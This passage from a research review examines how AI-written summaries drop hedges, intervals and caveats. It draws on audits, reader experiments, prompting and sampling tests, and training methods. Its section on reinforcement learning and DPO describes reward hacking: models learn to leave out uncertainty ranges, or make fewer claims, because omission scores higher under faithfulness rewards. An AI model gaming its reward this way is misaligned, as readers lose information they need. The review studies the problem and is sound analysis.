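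All these language tests use questions and answers, where a hedge normally expresses the model's own doubt. Fein and colleagues reasonably assume that a good reward model should prefer "The answer is Paris" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris" when Paris is correct. In a summary, a hedge expresses the researchers' doubt. Training that works well for questions could therefore teach a model to drop hedges that a summary needs, though the model might instead learn to treat the two tasks differently.

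One of the four preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined consists of human judgements of summaries, but they published only pooled results. No test seems to have compared how the base, instruction-trained and preference-trained versions of one model summarize the same hedged findings. For now, preference training is a plausible cause of lost hedges in summaries, but the only good evidence for it comes from a related task.

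## Deployed systems and what readers take away

Most of the experiments described so far test summaries that researchers requested. Many people now read AI summaries they didn't ask for, because Google puts an *AI Overview*, an answer that its Gemini model writes from web pages, above its ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a field experiment in which these overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%. If a page gives a range and the overview gives one figure, a reader who doesn't click won't see the range.

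### What three audits counted

Xu and colleagues collected overviews for trending US searches in March and April 2026. In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues asked Google 3,611 health questions for *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) and got an overview for 96.4% of them. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) project, journalists at public broadcasters rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

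| Audit | What it checked | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98,020 claims in overviews | The cited pages did not mention the claim, contradicted it or disagreed about it | 11.0% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | 12,175 overview statements with citations | None of the pages cited for the statement supported it | about 43% |
| EBU | More than 3,000 whole answers | A journalist found at least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |

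None of these rates separately measures lost hedges, intervals or conditions, and the first is sometimes misreported as "one claim in nine is wrong". Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into small claims and compare each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. By this check, 7.0% of claims appeared on none of those pages, 2.7% contradicted a page and 1.4% concerned something on which the pages disagreed. The researchers label the first group "Omitted", but the overview added these claims, which is the reverse of omission as defined here. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's classifications and agreed with 98.

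The 11.0% rate may be too high because the researchers did not collect the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some claims about weather forecasts were also wrongly flagged because the pages had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

But some of the 89% of claims that passed had probably lost qualifiers, because a claim could pass even if the cited pages supported it only by inference. For example, one overview gave about 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the show's average length as three and a half hours. The overview presented a reasonable guess as a scheduled time, and the claim still counted as consistent with its sources. Claims supported only by inference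 made up 4.4% of the total, though many may be harmless. The audit also checked only claims that appeared in the overviews, so it could not detect a missing uncertainty range or a missing side of a finding.

Cited pages disagreed on 1.4% of claims, far below the roughly one half that Liu and colleagues found with ConflictScore. They had deliberately chosen web pages that conflict, whereas more than a third of the overviews here were about sports, where pages seldom disagree about results. Only 74 of the 7,583 overviews were about health.

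In those 74, the cited pages supported 94.8% of the claims. Agnoli and colleagues put the figure for health at 56.7%, in the same product and the same year. Part of the gap must come from the questions. Theirs came from HealthBench, a collection of realistic health conversations, and averaged 44 words, while trending searches are mostly a few words long. Agnoli and colleagues also used a different rule. They checked a statement only against the pages attached to it, so it could fail even if another page in the same overview supported it. Their automatic checker was strict as well. It disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, and in 16 of those the humans had found support that it missed. The 56.7% includes a correction for such mistakes, but the correction is rough because it is based on only 100 statements.

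Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. The overviews earned 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points. These scores are more relevant to this report than a citation check because accuracy includes hedging when the evidence is uncertain, and completeness includes caveats and warning signs. But the accuracy score doesn't distinguish false statements from firm statements about disputed evidence. The low completeness score also doesn't prove that Gemini dropped caveats from its sources, because the physicians described an ideal answer and the cited pages may have lacked those caveats too.

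The audit also found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported its statements. This matters for anyone who uses citations as a sign of quality, because an overview can give good advice that its sources don't contain or faithfully repeat a poor page.

The EBU's headline figure, that 45% of answers had a significant issue, is the hardest to apply to uncertainty. The EBU found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, in 31% of answers and major accuracy problems in 20%. These add up to more than 45%, so the two categories could account for every answer with a significant issue. The journalists also rated whether an answer gave enough context and kept opinion apart from fact, and the full report has separate parts on over-confidence and editorialization. A lost caveat would belong under one of these headings, not under sourcing, which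 was the main reason Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers.

The assistants seem to have improved during 2025. According to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant issues fell from 51% in the BBC's first study to 37% in the EBU's. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and the sources were news stories, which contain fewer uncertainty ranges than research papers.

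### What readers understood

An error in a summary matters most if it changes what the reader believes. The best trial of comprehension is HIET-1, which Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) describe in *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*. They randomly assigned 465 adults to read either three plain language summaries written with ChatGPT or the three published human-written summaries of the same reviews, then asked everyone ten questions.

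The 453 people in the analysis scored 88.9% on average with the AI-assisted summaries and 89.0% with the human ones. The difference had a 95% interval of about two percentage points either way. Devane and colleagues had decided in advance to count the AI-assisted summaries as no worse if any disadvantage was smaller than 10 points, and the result is well within that limit. Ratings of trustworthiness were also similar (3.98 and 3.91).

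However, people had checked the AI-assisted summaries before the trial and corrected numerical errors in them. The trial is therefore good evidence for summaries that a model drafts and a person checks, but it doesn't test the unchecked text that a chatbot user gets. The total score also can't show whether readers understood how certain the evidence was. If a summary omits a caveat and no question covers it, its readers will score just as well. With both groups near 90%, the questions may also have been too easy to reveal small differences.

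Readers can learn a lot from a model's summary for reasons other than human editing. *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people remembered facts about historical events. People who read AI summaries scored higher than readers of expert-written blog posts in one experiment and readers of Wikipedia articles in another. The advantage remained even when the AI summaries were politically biased. This suggests that readers can absorb a clear but slanted account very efficiently, so AI summaries could help or hurt their understanding of two-sided findings.

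### How readers interpret general claims

A reader may also take a sentence to mean more than its writer intended. *Generics in science communication* examines this with generics, which are claims about a whole category, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". Laypeople judged such statements more generalizable and credible than most scientists did. The two models tested, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek, rated them even higher than laypeople did.

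A claim could therefore become broader in two steps. A model might summarize an average effect in one trial as "the drug works for people with chronic pain", and a lay reader might then think it works for nearly everyone with the condition.

The finding is also relevant to Grawitch's objection that a change from past to present tense may be a normal part of summarizing. If laypeople find generics more convincing than scientists do, a summarizer should be more careful with them when writing for the public. But the study compares how different groups interpret generics, and doesn't establish how much a reader's belief would change if "reduced" became "reduces", the change that drove many of the overgeneralization rates.

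### Misleading summaries and memory

Some people read a summary after the original; a doctor might read a trial report in the spring and a summary of it in the autumn. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) tested whether a misleading summary can change what people remember. Participants watched an animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. One to two days later, they read a summary of the video and answered 12 two-option questions. The most important question was whether the junction had a stop sign or a yield sign.

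Participants whose summary named the correct sign got this question right 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those whose summary named the wrong sign. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) adds that the effect was the same whether the researchers told participants that an AI or a person wrote the summary.

The researchers made the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text so that it named the other sign, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), so the errors were not a model's own. The article's description of 44.8% as "worse than a coin toss" is too strong. If the 328 participants in the analysis were split about evenly, the 95% interval runs from about 37% to 52%, which includes 50%.

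The gap between the groups is far too large to be chance, though altered memories may not explain all of it. Someone who never noticed the sign would probably take the answer from the summary, which would be right in one group and wrong in the other. This may make little practical difference, because the person ends up with a false belief either way.

The experiment with the accident video has only limited relevance to most readers of research summaries. They haven't read the paper, so they depend completely on the summary and have no memory of the paper for it to distort. The error in the experiment also replaced one detail with another, whereas a summary that gives "5.5%" without its interval leaves a detail out and contains nothing false to remember. A reader who once saw the range may or may not forget it. The experiment is most relevant to the doctor with the trial report, and to errors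 that contradict the source, such as "no effect" where the paper reported that it could not detect one.

Sim and colleagues also had ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the videos, and 19 didn't mention the collision. This is probably because these models followed the video poorly, a difficulty that doesn't arise when a model summarizes text.

Experiments with text are a closer match. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) gave 432 people an accurate written account of a domestic violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the team reports that errors in such a report distorted people's memory and perception of the incident, and that two safeguards, including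 active review, only partly protected against this.

In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people read an article, then gave some of them AI summaries or chatbot conversations containing deliberate falsehoods. Deccan Herald reports that these people formed false memories, remembered less of the true information and felt less confident about what they did remember. A bad summary could apparently leave readers unsure of things they had read correctly. But PsyPost points out that the researchers tested memory immediately and used a single article, while people who care about a topic usually have several sources. None of these experiments tested the subtler error of leaving out a hedge.

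### Trust and influence

The evidence suggests that readers can't reliably discount overstatement in AI summaries by trusting them less than other texts, partly because they often can't tell which texts a model wrote. In HIET-1, readers attributed summaries to AI at nearly the same rate whether they were AI-assisted (56.3%) or human-written (55.4%).

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with relevant training three versions of each machine-learning abstract: the original, a rewrite by Llama 3.1 8B, and one that Llama had written from the full paper. The participants could not reliably tell the versions apart, although they were confident in their guesses. They rated the rewritten abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the fully generated ones worst.

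Akpinar and colleagues asked survey respondents whether an abstract seemed trustworthy, not whether it matched the paper. Belem and colleagues found that when models paraphrased abstracts, they raised the certainty of claims much more often than they lowered it, so a rewrite could become both less faithful and more trusted. This is only a possibility, because Akpinar and colleagues didn't measure certainty. They also used a small model, whose weaknesses may explain the poor ratings for fully generated abstracts.

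Even readers who say they distrust AI summaries may follow them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. They ranked the summaries below the reviews and said they would side with the reviews if the two conflicted. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it above the reviews. A warning label that encourages scepticism might not help much, because the participants were already sceptical and didn't notice the influence.

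AI summaries can have a large effect on decisions, at least in shopping. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports an experiment at the University of California, San Diego, in which 84% would buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews, compared with 52% after reading the original reviews. A summary that left out the complaints would raise sales even if readers trusted both texts equally, so the gap doesn't measure trust alone. Leaving out one side of a two-sided medical finding could likewise lead a patient to choose a treatment after reading only about its benefits, although a medical decision usually involves more thought and a doctor's advice.

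### A range or a single figure

None of these experiments compares readers who see an interval with readers who see only the central figure, so they don't show how much a dropped interval changes what people believe. In the statin experiment described earlier, people estimated the risk of side effects far more accurately from numbers than from words such as "common". That is a reason to print numbers, but it doesn't settle whether to print the interval along with the central figure.

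Lytsy and colleagues found that even trained people often mistake intervals for probability ranges, but for many everyday decisions this mistake may do little harm. A worker who misreads "5.5% (95% interval 2 to 9)" in this way still learns that job losses could be much smaller or larger than 5.5%, which they couldn't learn from "5.5%" alone.

The effect on trust is harder to predict, because a range might make the economists look either ignorant or honest. Lower trust in the estimate would sometimes be appropriate, since readers should rely less on 5.5% when the interval runs from −4% to 15% than when it runs from 5% to 6%. A good test would vary the width of the interval and check whether readers are less confident when it is wider. It would also ask questions that readers can't answer from a single figure, such as whether a loss of 3% would be surprising.

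## Prompts, sampling settings and checks after writing

Someone who wants a summary to keep the source's caveats can ask for them in the prompt, change the sampling settings that control word choice, or check the summary afterwards. Researchers have directly tested how the first two affect hedges and conclusions, but most tests of checking have looked at other kinds of error.

### Asking a model to keep the certainty

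Belem and colleagues cumulatively added three instructions to their prompts for science sentences: "Preserve semantics of the original text", then "Do not hallucinate", then "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, average distortion across the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

General instructions that didn't mention certainty produced most of the improvement, lowering distortion to 42.8% for paraphrases and 47.3% for news. But models given only these instructions still raised certainty more often than they lowered it (1.9 times as often in the news rewrites). Only the third instruction brought rises and falls roughly into balance. The full set of instructions cut rises in certainty from 26.7% to 19.4% of paraphrases, but cut falls only from 23.9% to 20.7%.

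A model's overstatements and understatements can mislead readers even when they average out. Suppose a model rewrites "Fast adoption may cost jobs" as "Fast adoption costs jobs", and "Smoking causes lung cancer" as "Smoking may cause lung cancer". The average shift is about zero, but both sentences are wrong, and the opposite error doesn't help someone who reads only one of them. Together, the two errors make the weak finding sound stronger than the established one. A reader who knew that a model usually overstated findings could discount its claims a little, but if the errors go both ways, the reader can't tell which claims to discount.

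The remaining 40% may overstate how often the instructions failed, because some of it is probably noise from the judge and the paraphrase prompt still discouraged models from copying the source's hedges. Belem and colleagues did not test the certainty instruction on its own, and they did not test any of the three on radiology sentences or whole summaries.

### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two longer prompts. One included the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in an earlier study. The other included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies. The table shows net overgeneralization for 100 medical abstracts.

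| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |

Overall, asking for accuracy made the odds of a generalized conclusion 1.9 times as high (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's increase is far too large to be chance, but Claude's decrease could be chance because it amounts to seven summaries. Still, a prompt that backfires with one model may be harmless with another. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 methods for reducing bias, and UC San Diego similarly reports that the results were mixed, with some methods working for specific models.

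Part of the increase in the older GPT models was an improvement. When the prompt asked for accuracy, GPT-3.5 Turbo's net count (conclusions broadened minus conclusions narrowed) rose by 17 across all 200 abstracts. It broadened ten more conclusions and narrowed seven fewer, and narrowing a conclusion is also unfaithful. This doesn't explain DeepSeek's result, since DeepSeek broadened 67 conclusions with that prompt, compared with 29 without it.

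Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that asking a model to avoid inaccuracies may work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, though they haven't tested this. A simpler explanation may be that the model isn't told what counts as inaccurate. "Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" contains no wrong name or number, so a model could write it and still appear to follow the instruction. "Preserve the degree of certainty" names a feature that the model can find in the source. Naming the details to include also helped in the newsletter summaries by Zorcic and colleagues.

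Some general requests, such as "Preserve semantics" and "Do not hallucinate", did reduce distortion. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so comparing them doesn't show whether specific requests work better than general ones. A fair test would give the same models both kinds of request and score certainty and breadth separately.

Detailed instructions don't remove the gap in faithfulness between models and human writers either. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu and colleagues found that human summaries were more faithful than the models' in 74% of comparisons when the prompt was minimal and 68% when it was detailed.

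Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, tried repeating a sentence or two from the source at the end of the prompt. In this pilot with eight abstracts, summaries shared more words with the abstract when the prompt repeated sentences, whether key or random. Repeating the sentence that contains an interval might help a model keep it, but the study didn't measure whether summaries kept intervals or hedges.

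Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers automatically add an instruction to report results in the past tense, but they did not test this. The instruction would probably lower the overgeneralization rates they measure, because their coding depends heavily on tense. However, a summary such as "Dulaglutide was safe and effective" would still omit the doses and the 26-week limit.

### An illustrative prompt

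The following prompt for the invented job study names what the summary must keep. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it.

> Summarize this study in two or three sentences for a reader with no training in economics. For both job losses and job gains, give the central estimate, both ends of the 95% interval, and the assumed speed of adoption. Then give the result under slow adoption. Sound exactly as certain as the authors do. Do not turn "could not detect an effect" into "no effect", and do not calculate a net figure. If any of these details is missing from the study, say so.

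The prompt rules out a net figure because the economists didn't report one. Its last sentence gives the model an alternative to inventing an interval. A user who hasn't read the study could ask more generally for "every main result, with its range, its conditions and any result that points the other way".

### Temperature

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one. *Temperature* is a setting that changes these probabilities before the draw. If a word has probability p at temperature 1, then at temperature T it has probability

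p^(1/T) ÷ sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words

Lowering the temperature makes likely words likelier still. At 0, the model always takes the most likely word, which is called *greedy decoding*.

Suppose that after "Fast adoption" a model gives "will" a probability of 40%, "may" 35% and "could" 25%. It hedges 60% of the time at temperature 1 and about 54% at 0.5. At 0 it always picks the most likely word, "will", so it never hedges. If "may" had been the most likely word, it would always hedge. A low temperature therefore makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more faithful. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that low temperatures reinforce associations learned in training.

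The two main studies seem to give opposite advice:

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarize an abstract | Rewrite one sentence |
| Temperatures compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Models | Older ones, used through a programming interface | Five, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-5.4-nano |
| What counts as a fault | A generalized conclusion | Any change in certainty |
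| Result at temperature 0 | Generalized conclusions 76% less likely | Distortion 9% to 20% higher |

The 76% reduction is in the odds of a generalized conclusion, so if 60% of summaries had one at temperature 0.7, about 26% would have one at temperature 0. That is still a large effect, though it is based on only 400 summaries at temperature 0. In the other study, most of the extra distortion made sentences sound more certain.

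Both results can be right, because a summary can stay in the past tense and lose a "may", or switch to the present tense and keep it. The results may also differ because greedy decoding leads models to copy more of an abstract, including its past tense, while the prompt for science paraphrases discouraged copying. Belem and colleagues measured certainty directly and used newer models, so their result deserves more weight for someone who mainly wants to keep hedges. It doesn't support choosing temperature 0.

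Other tests suggest that temperature matters less than these figures imply. Liu and colleagues found that human summaries remained more faithful than AI summaries at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano averaged 2.48 detected errors per rewritten document at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1, but documents varied so much that the difference could be noise.

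Many people can no longer set the temperature. According to Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*, a guide for programmers, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onwards reject requests that set a temperature, while Gemini silently ignores the setting. LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to different models, documents the same restriction for Claude Fable 5.1. Peters and Chin-Yee's 2025 advice to use temperature 0 therefore applies mainly to older models and to open models that people run themselves.

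### Extracting the figures first

Instead of summarizing a paper directly, a model could first copy its results into a table and then write from the table. For the job study, the table would be:

| Outcome | Condition | Estimate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses | Fast adoption | 5.5% | 2% | 9% |
| Job gains | Fast adoption | 3.5% | 1% | 6% |
| Employment | Slow adoption | No effect detected | Not given | Not given |

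A missing bound or condition is easier to notice in a table than in a paragraph. Simple arithmetic can also catch some mistakes. If the model copied the loss as 6.5%, the figure would still lie between 2% and 9%, but it would no longer be in the middle of the interval. (This check works only for intervals that should be symmetrical.)

*AutoForest* (2026) describes a system that extracts the raw numbers behind an estimate. For an outcome such as death, a model finds the number of events and patients in each group and explains where it found them. A researcher can inspect and correct every value. Ordinary software can then calculate the interval, even if the paper's text doesn't give one. For example, if 20 of 100 treated patients and 30 of 100 others die, the risk ratio is 0.67, and its 95% interval is

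0.67 × e^(±1.96 × √(1/20 − 1/100 + 1/30 − 1/100)), or about 0.41 to 1.09

*Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via Reinforcement Learning-Based Numeric Reasoning* (2025) proposes a similar extraction step, followed by explicit rules that turn the numbers into a conclusion. But a rule that treated every interval containing 1 as "no difference" would hide the possible benefit in this example.

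Extraction also introduces errors. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* found that the model's most common error was marking information as "not specified" when the paper contained it. The model also sometimes gave only a p-value when the researchers had asked for the size of the effect. The model was right where the human reviewer was wrong in 3.25% of fields in one review and 1.16% in another.

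*meta-pipe* (2026) adds automatic checks for impossible or inconsistent values, but it cannot reliably extract data from figures, supplements or complex multi-page tables, where papers often put their intervals. No study seems to have tested whether summaries written from an extracted table keep more intervals than summaries written directly from the same papers.

### Comparing each claim with the source

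A second model can check a finished summary claim by claim. The checking prompt in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) requires evidence for every meaningful part of a claim, including quantities and qualifiers, and an exact quotation for each claim that passes. It also compares two summaries in both directions, so it can find facts that either one lacks. A two-way check between a source and its summary could detect a missing uncertainty range as well as a wrong one.

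Checks that look only for contradictions will miss most forms of collapse. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a claim only if the evidence against it exceeds a threshold. Limiting edits is sensible because a full rewrite could change correct hedges. But if a source gives an interval and a condition along with its estimate, the system would probably leave "Estimated job losses are 5.5%" unchanged, because the claim omits them without contradicting the source.

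*Attributable by Construction* (2026) reports a test of a system that extracts claims from several news articles, rewrites them as a summary and verifies the result. The system's faithfulness score was 0.91 with verification and 0.86 without. The metric and the verifier both test for entailment, so some of the gain may come from their similarity.

*Grounded Optimization* reports a much larger effect. At temperature 0, a full set of checks reduced detected errors from 2.48 to 0.12 per document. However, the checks set one category of error to zero by construction. Without it, total detected errors across all four temperatures fell from 33 to 17. The paper measured errors in personal documents, not lost hedges in research summaries.

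### Choosing among several drafts

*Reranking* means having a model write several drafts and keeping the one that scores best. HERMAN did this for quantities in news summaries. Belem and colleagues propose reranking for hedges, and also propose showing the model examples of faithful rewrites, but they tested neither.

If each draft had an independent 40% chance of distorting certainty, all four drafts in a set would do so about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). The real benefit would be smaller, because drafts of the same sentence tend to share errors and the judge can pick the wrong draft. Reranking also requires drafts that differ, so it would be nearly useless at temperature 0.

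The rule used to score drafts can also favour those that leave out a range or one side of a finding. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) warns that choosing the draft with the fewest detected errors can reward drafts that make fewer claims. Suppose one draft is "New technology could destroy 9% of jobs", which a checker counts as one supported claim, and another gives the full finding in five claims but misprints one bound. The first draft wins if only errors count. If the score is supported claims minus unsupported ones, the second wins by 3 to 1. The paper selects training examples with a score that rewards coverage, but the same idea applies to choosing a draft.

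### Human review

People can correct a model's errors before anyone else reads the summary, as they did before the HIET-1 trial, and there are often many to correct. *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a pilot study of 356 AI-drafted clinical notes in which 18% had omissions, 11.5% had invented content and 5.3% had an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. In another study, AI cut the median time to complete a rehabilitation discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10, but 9 of the 11 summaries sampled for safety had at least one error that a therapist needed to check.

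A reviewer who judges a summary as a whole may forgive an error in one part of it, as many benchmark annotators seem to have done. Zhang and colleagues also found unsupported claims inside individual sentences that people had labelled faithful. Checking each estimate, interval and condition separately is probably safer than asking whether a sentence seems right. Even careful reviewers differ. In *LitSumm*, a project that summarizes research on RNA, three people rated all 50 summaries in a test set, and some missed the subtler errors.

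A model can help the reviewer if it is separately instructed to look for mistakes. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, two models working in sequence found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document and flagged content inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. When they were not told to look for errors, the models tended to repeat those in their sources, including an invalid trial number.

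Human review works best when the reviewer already knows the subject, but many people who ask for a summary don't. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) compared six versions of a review of research on food systems, a field they knew well. They concluded that better prompts could fix most of the problems, but only if the user had the expertise to notice them. Someone new to a subject can still find a summary's main estimate in the paper and check whether a range or condition appears beside it, though this won't reveal a contrary result elsewhere in the text.

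## Training models to keep hedges, ranges and balance

Users have to repeat an instruction such as "preserve the degree of certainty" in every request, and even the best prompts in the rewriting experiments left a lot of distortion. Developers can instead train the model on examples of good and bad summaries. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly to stop models from making unsupported claims. This training can reduce errors, but it can also teach a model to drop uncertainty ranges.

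### Preference optimization on pairs of summaries

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) is a form of preference optimization that needs no separate reward model. A developer collects pairs of summaries of the same document, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to reduce a loss on each pair. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, give the standard loss, which in simpler notation is

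loss = −log σ(β × log[π(preferred) ÷ π₀(preferred)] − β × log[π(rejected) ÷ π₀(rejected)])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a summary of the document, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy, usually the model as it was before training. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely training has made that summary. The number β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1.

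At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.41.

The loss depends only on how the two summaries compare. A model writes from left to right, so any words the summaries share before their first difference have the same probability in both and cancel out. If one summary contains "may reduce" where the other contains "reduces", nearly all the training signal concerns the hedge. But if both contain the same interval, the model learns almost nothing about keeping intervals from the pair.

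### Reinforcement learning with a faithfulness reward

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes new summaries during training and a scoring rule, the *reward*, rates them, whereas DPO usually relies on pairs collected in advance. With reinforcement learning, the model can find ways to raise its score that the developer never intended.

In a common version called GRPO, the model writes several summaries of each document, and each summary gets an *advantage*:

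advantage = its reward − the group's average reward

Training then makes summaries with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, with a limit on the size of each step.

Suppose the reward is the share of supported claims, and the model writes three drafts about the invented job study. All three begin "If adoption is fast, estimated job losses are 5.5%".

| Rest of the draft | Supported claims | Reward | Advantage |
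|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | +0.17 |
| "(95% interval 2 to 9)" | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | +0.17 |
| "(95% interval 2 to 8)" | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | −0.33 |

If a reward penalizes wrong intervals but gives nothing extra for correct ones, a model that sometimes makes mistakes scores higher by leaving intervals out. Suppose a summary scores 1 with a correct interval or none, and 0.5 with a wrong one. A model that misprints the interval in 10% of drafts then averages 0.95 when it includes one, compared with 1 when it leaves it out. Omitting the interval scores higher at any error rate above zero. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same problem if a developer prefers a draft with no interval to one with a misprint, because training on that pair teaches the model to avoid intervals as well as the wrong bound.

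Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained small models to answer questions about long texts. The main reward was 1 if the text supported every claim in the answer and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for poor formatting and thin answers. In one model's answers on a separate benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 85.2% to 95.4%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2. That works out to 12.1 supported claims per answer before training and 5.9 after, so the model made far fewer errors but also conveyed only about half as much correct information. Some of the lost claims may have been padding, though the test doesn't show how many.

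### What recent training methods reward

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 with DPO and compared the results with ordinary fine-tuning on good summaries alone. They made the rejected summaries for DPO by damaging the good ones. They used software to find named details, had a language model replace these with false ones, and then reworded some sentences and added unsupported information.

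| Parameters | Faithfulness, untrained | Faithfulness, fine-tuned | Faithfulness, DPO | Completeness out of 5, untrained | Completeness out of 5, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 2.57 | 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 3.22 | 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 3.30 | 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.30 | 3.80 |

For the two larger models, DPO did no better on faithfulness than ordinary fine-tuning. Completeness did not drop at any model size, probably because swapping details doesn't make a summary shorter, so the model did not learn to favor brevity.

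This method could teach a model that "2 to 8" is wrong when the source gives "2 to 9". It is much less likely to teach it that leaving out an interval is wrong, because no step deliberately removes intervals. Lakara and colleagues recognize that very short summaries can score well on faithfulness, so they evaluate their final models on the average of faithfulness and completeness, but they do not include completeness in the training loss.

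In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had each model write both summaries in a pair. Two automatic metrics then scored the summaries, one based on entailment and the other on sentence similarity to the source. The researchers kept a pair only if both metrics preferred the same summary, which removed 27% to 37% of pairs.

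On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, this training raised BART's score on AlignScore, a different entailment metric, from 61.9 to 86.6. BART is a small older model, and newer models gained much less. LLaMA 3.2 3B rose from 86.1 to 88.7, and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 82.5 to 83.2.

Requiring the two metrics to agree helps when only one of them is wrong, but not when both fail to detect a change from "may" to "will". The trained models also tended to leave out details that might have introduced an inconsistency. When ChatGPT compared overall quality, it rated their summaries better than those of ordinary fine-tuned models in only 39.0% to 51.4% of cases. This training could lead models to omit intervals, which are easy to get wrong and easy to leave out.

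Ye and colleagues also found that, on Reddit posts, three summarization models trained on people's preferences had lower AlignScores than versions without that training. The drop was large for BART (84.9 to 73.1) and GPT-J (89.6 to 81.5) but small for LLaMA (91.4 to 90.2). AlignScore measures factual consistency in general, so these results don't show whether the models lost hedges.

Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, built preference pairs from a model's own corrections. The model turned hospital notes into discharge instructions, a detector flagged unsupported content, and the model revised the text. Using DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the revisions over the originals reduced the hallucinations clinicians found in its test summaries from 29 to 15. Ordinary fine-tuning on clinician-written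 summaries had raised the number to 57, perhaps because clinicians include things they know that aren't in the notes.

The improvement came entirely from a drop in unsupported content, from 21 cases to 7. The number of facts that contradicted the notes stayed at 8. The best results used a detector that matches medical concepts in the summary to those in the notes, and it can flag missing concepts as well as unsupported ones. But it would match "possible pneumonia" in the notes to "pneumonia" in the summary, and so miss the dropped hedge.

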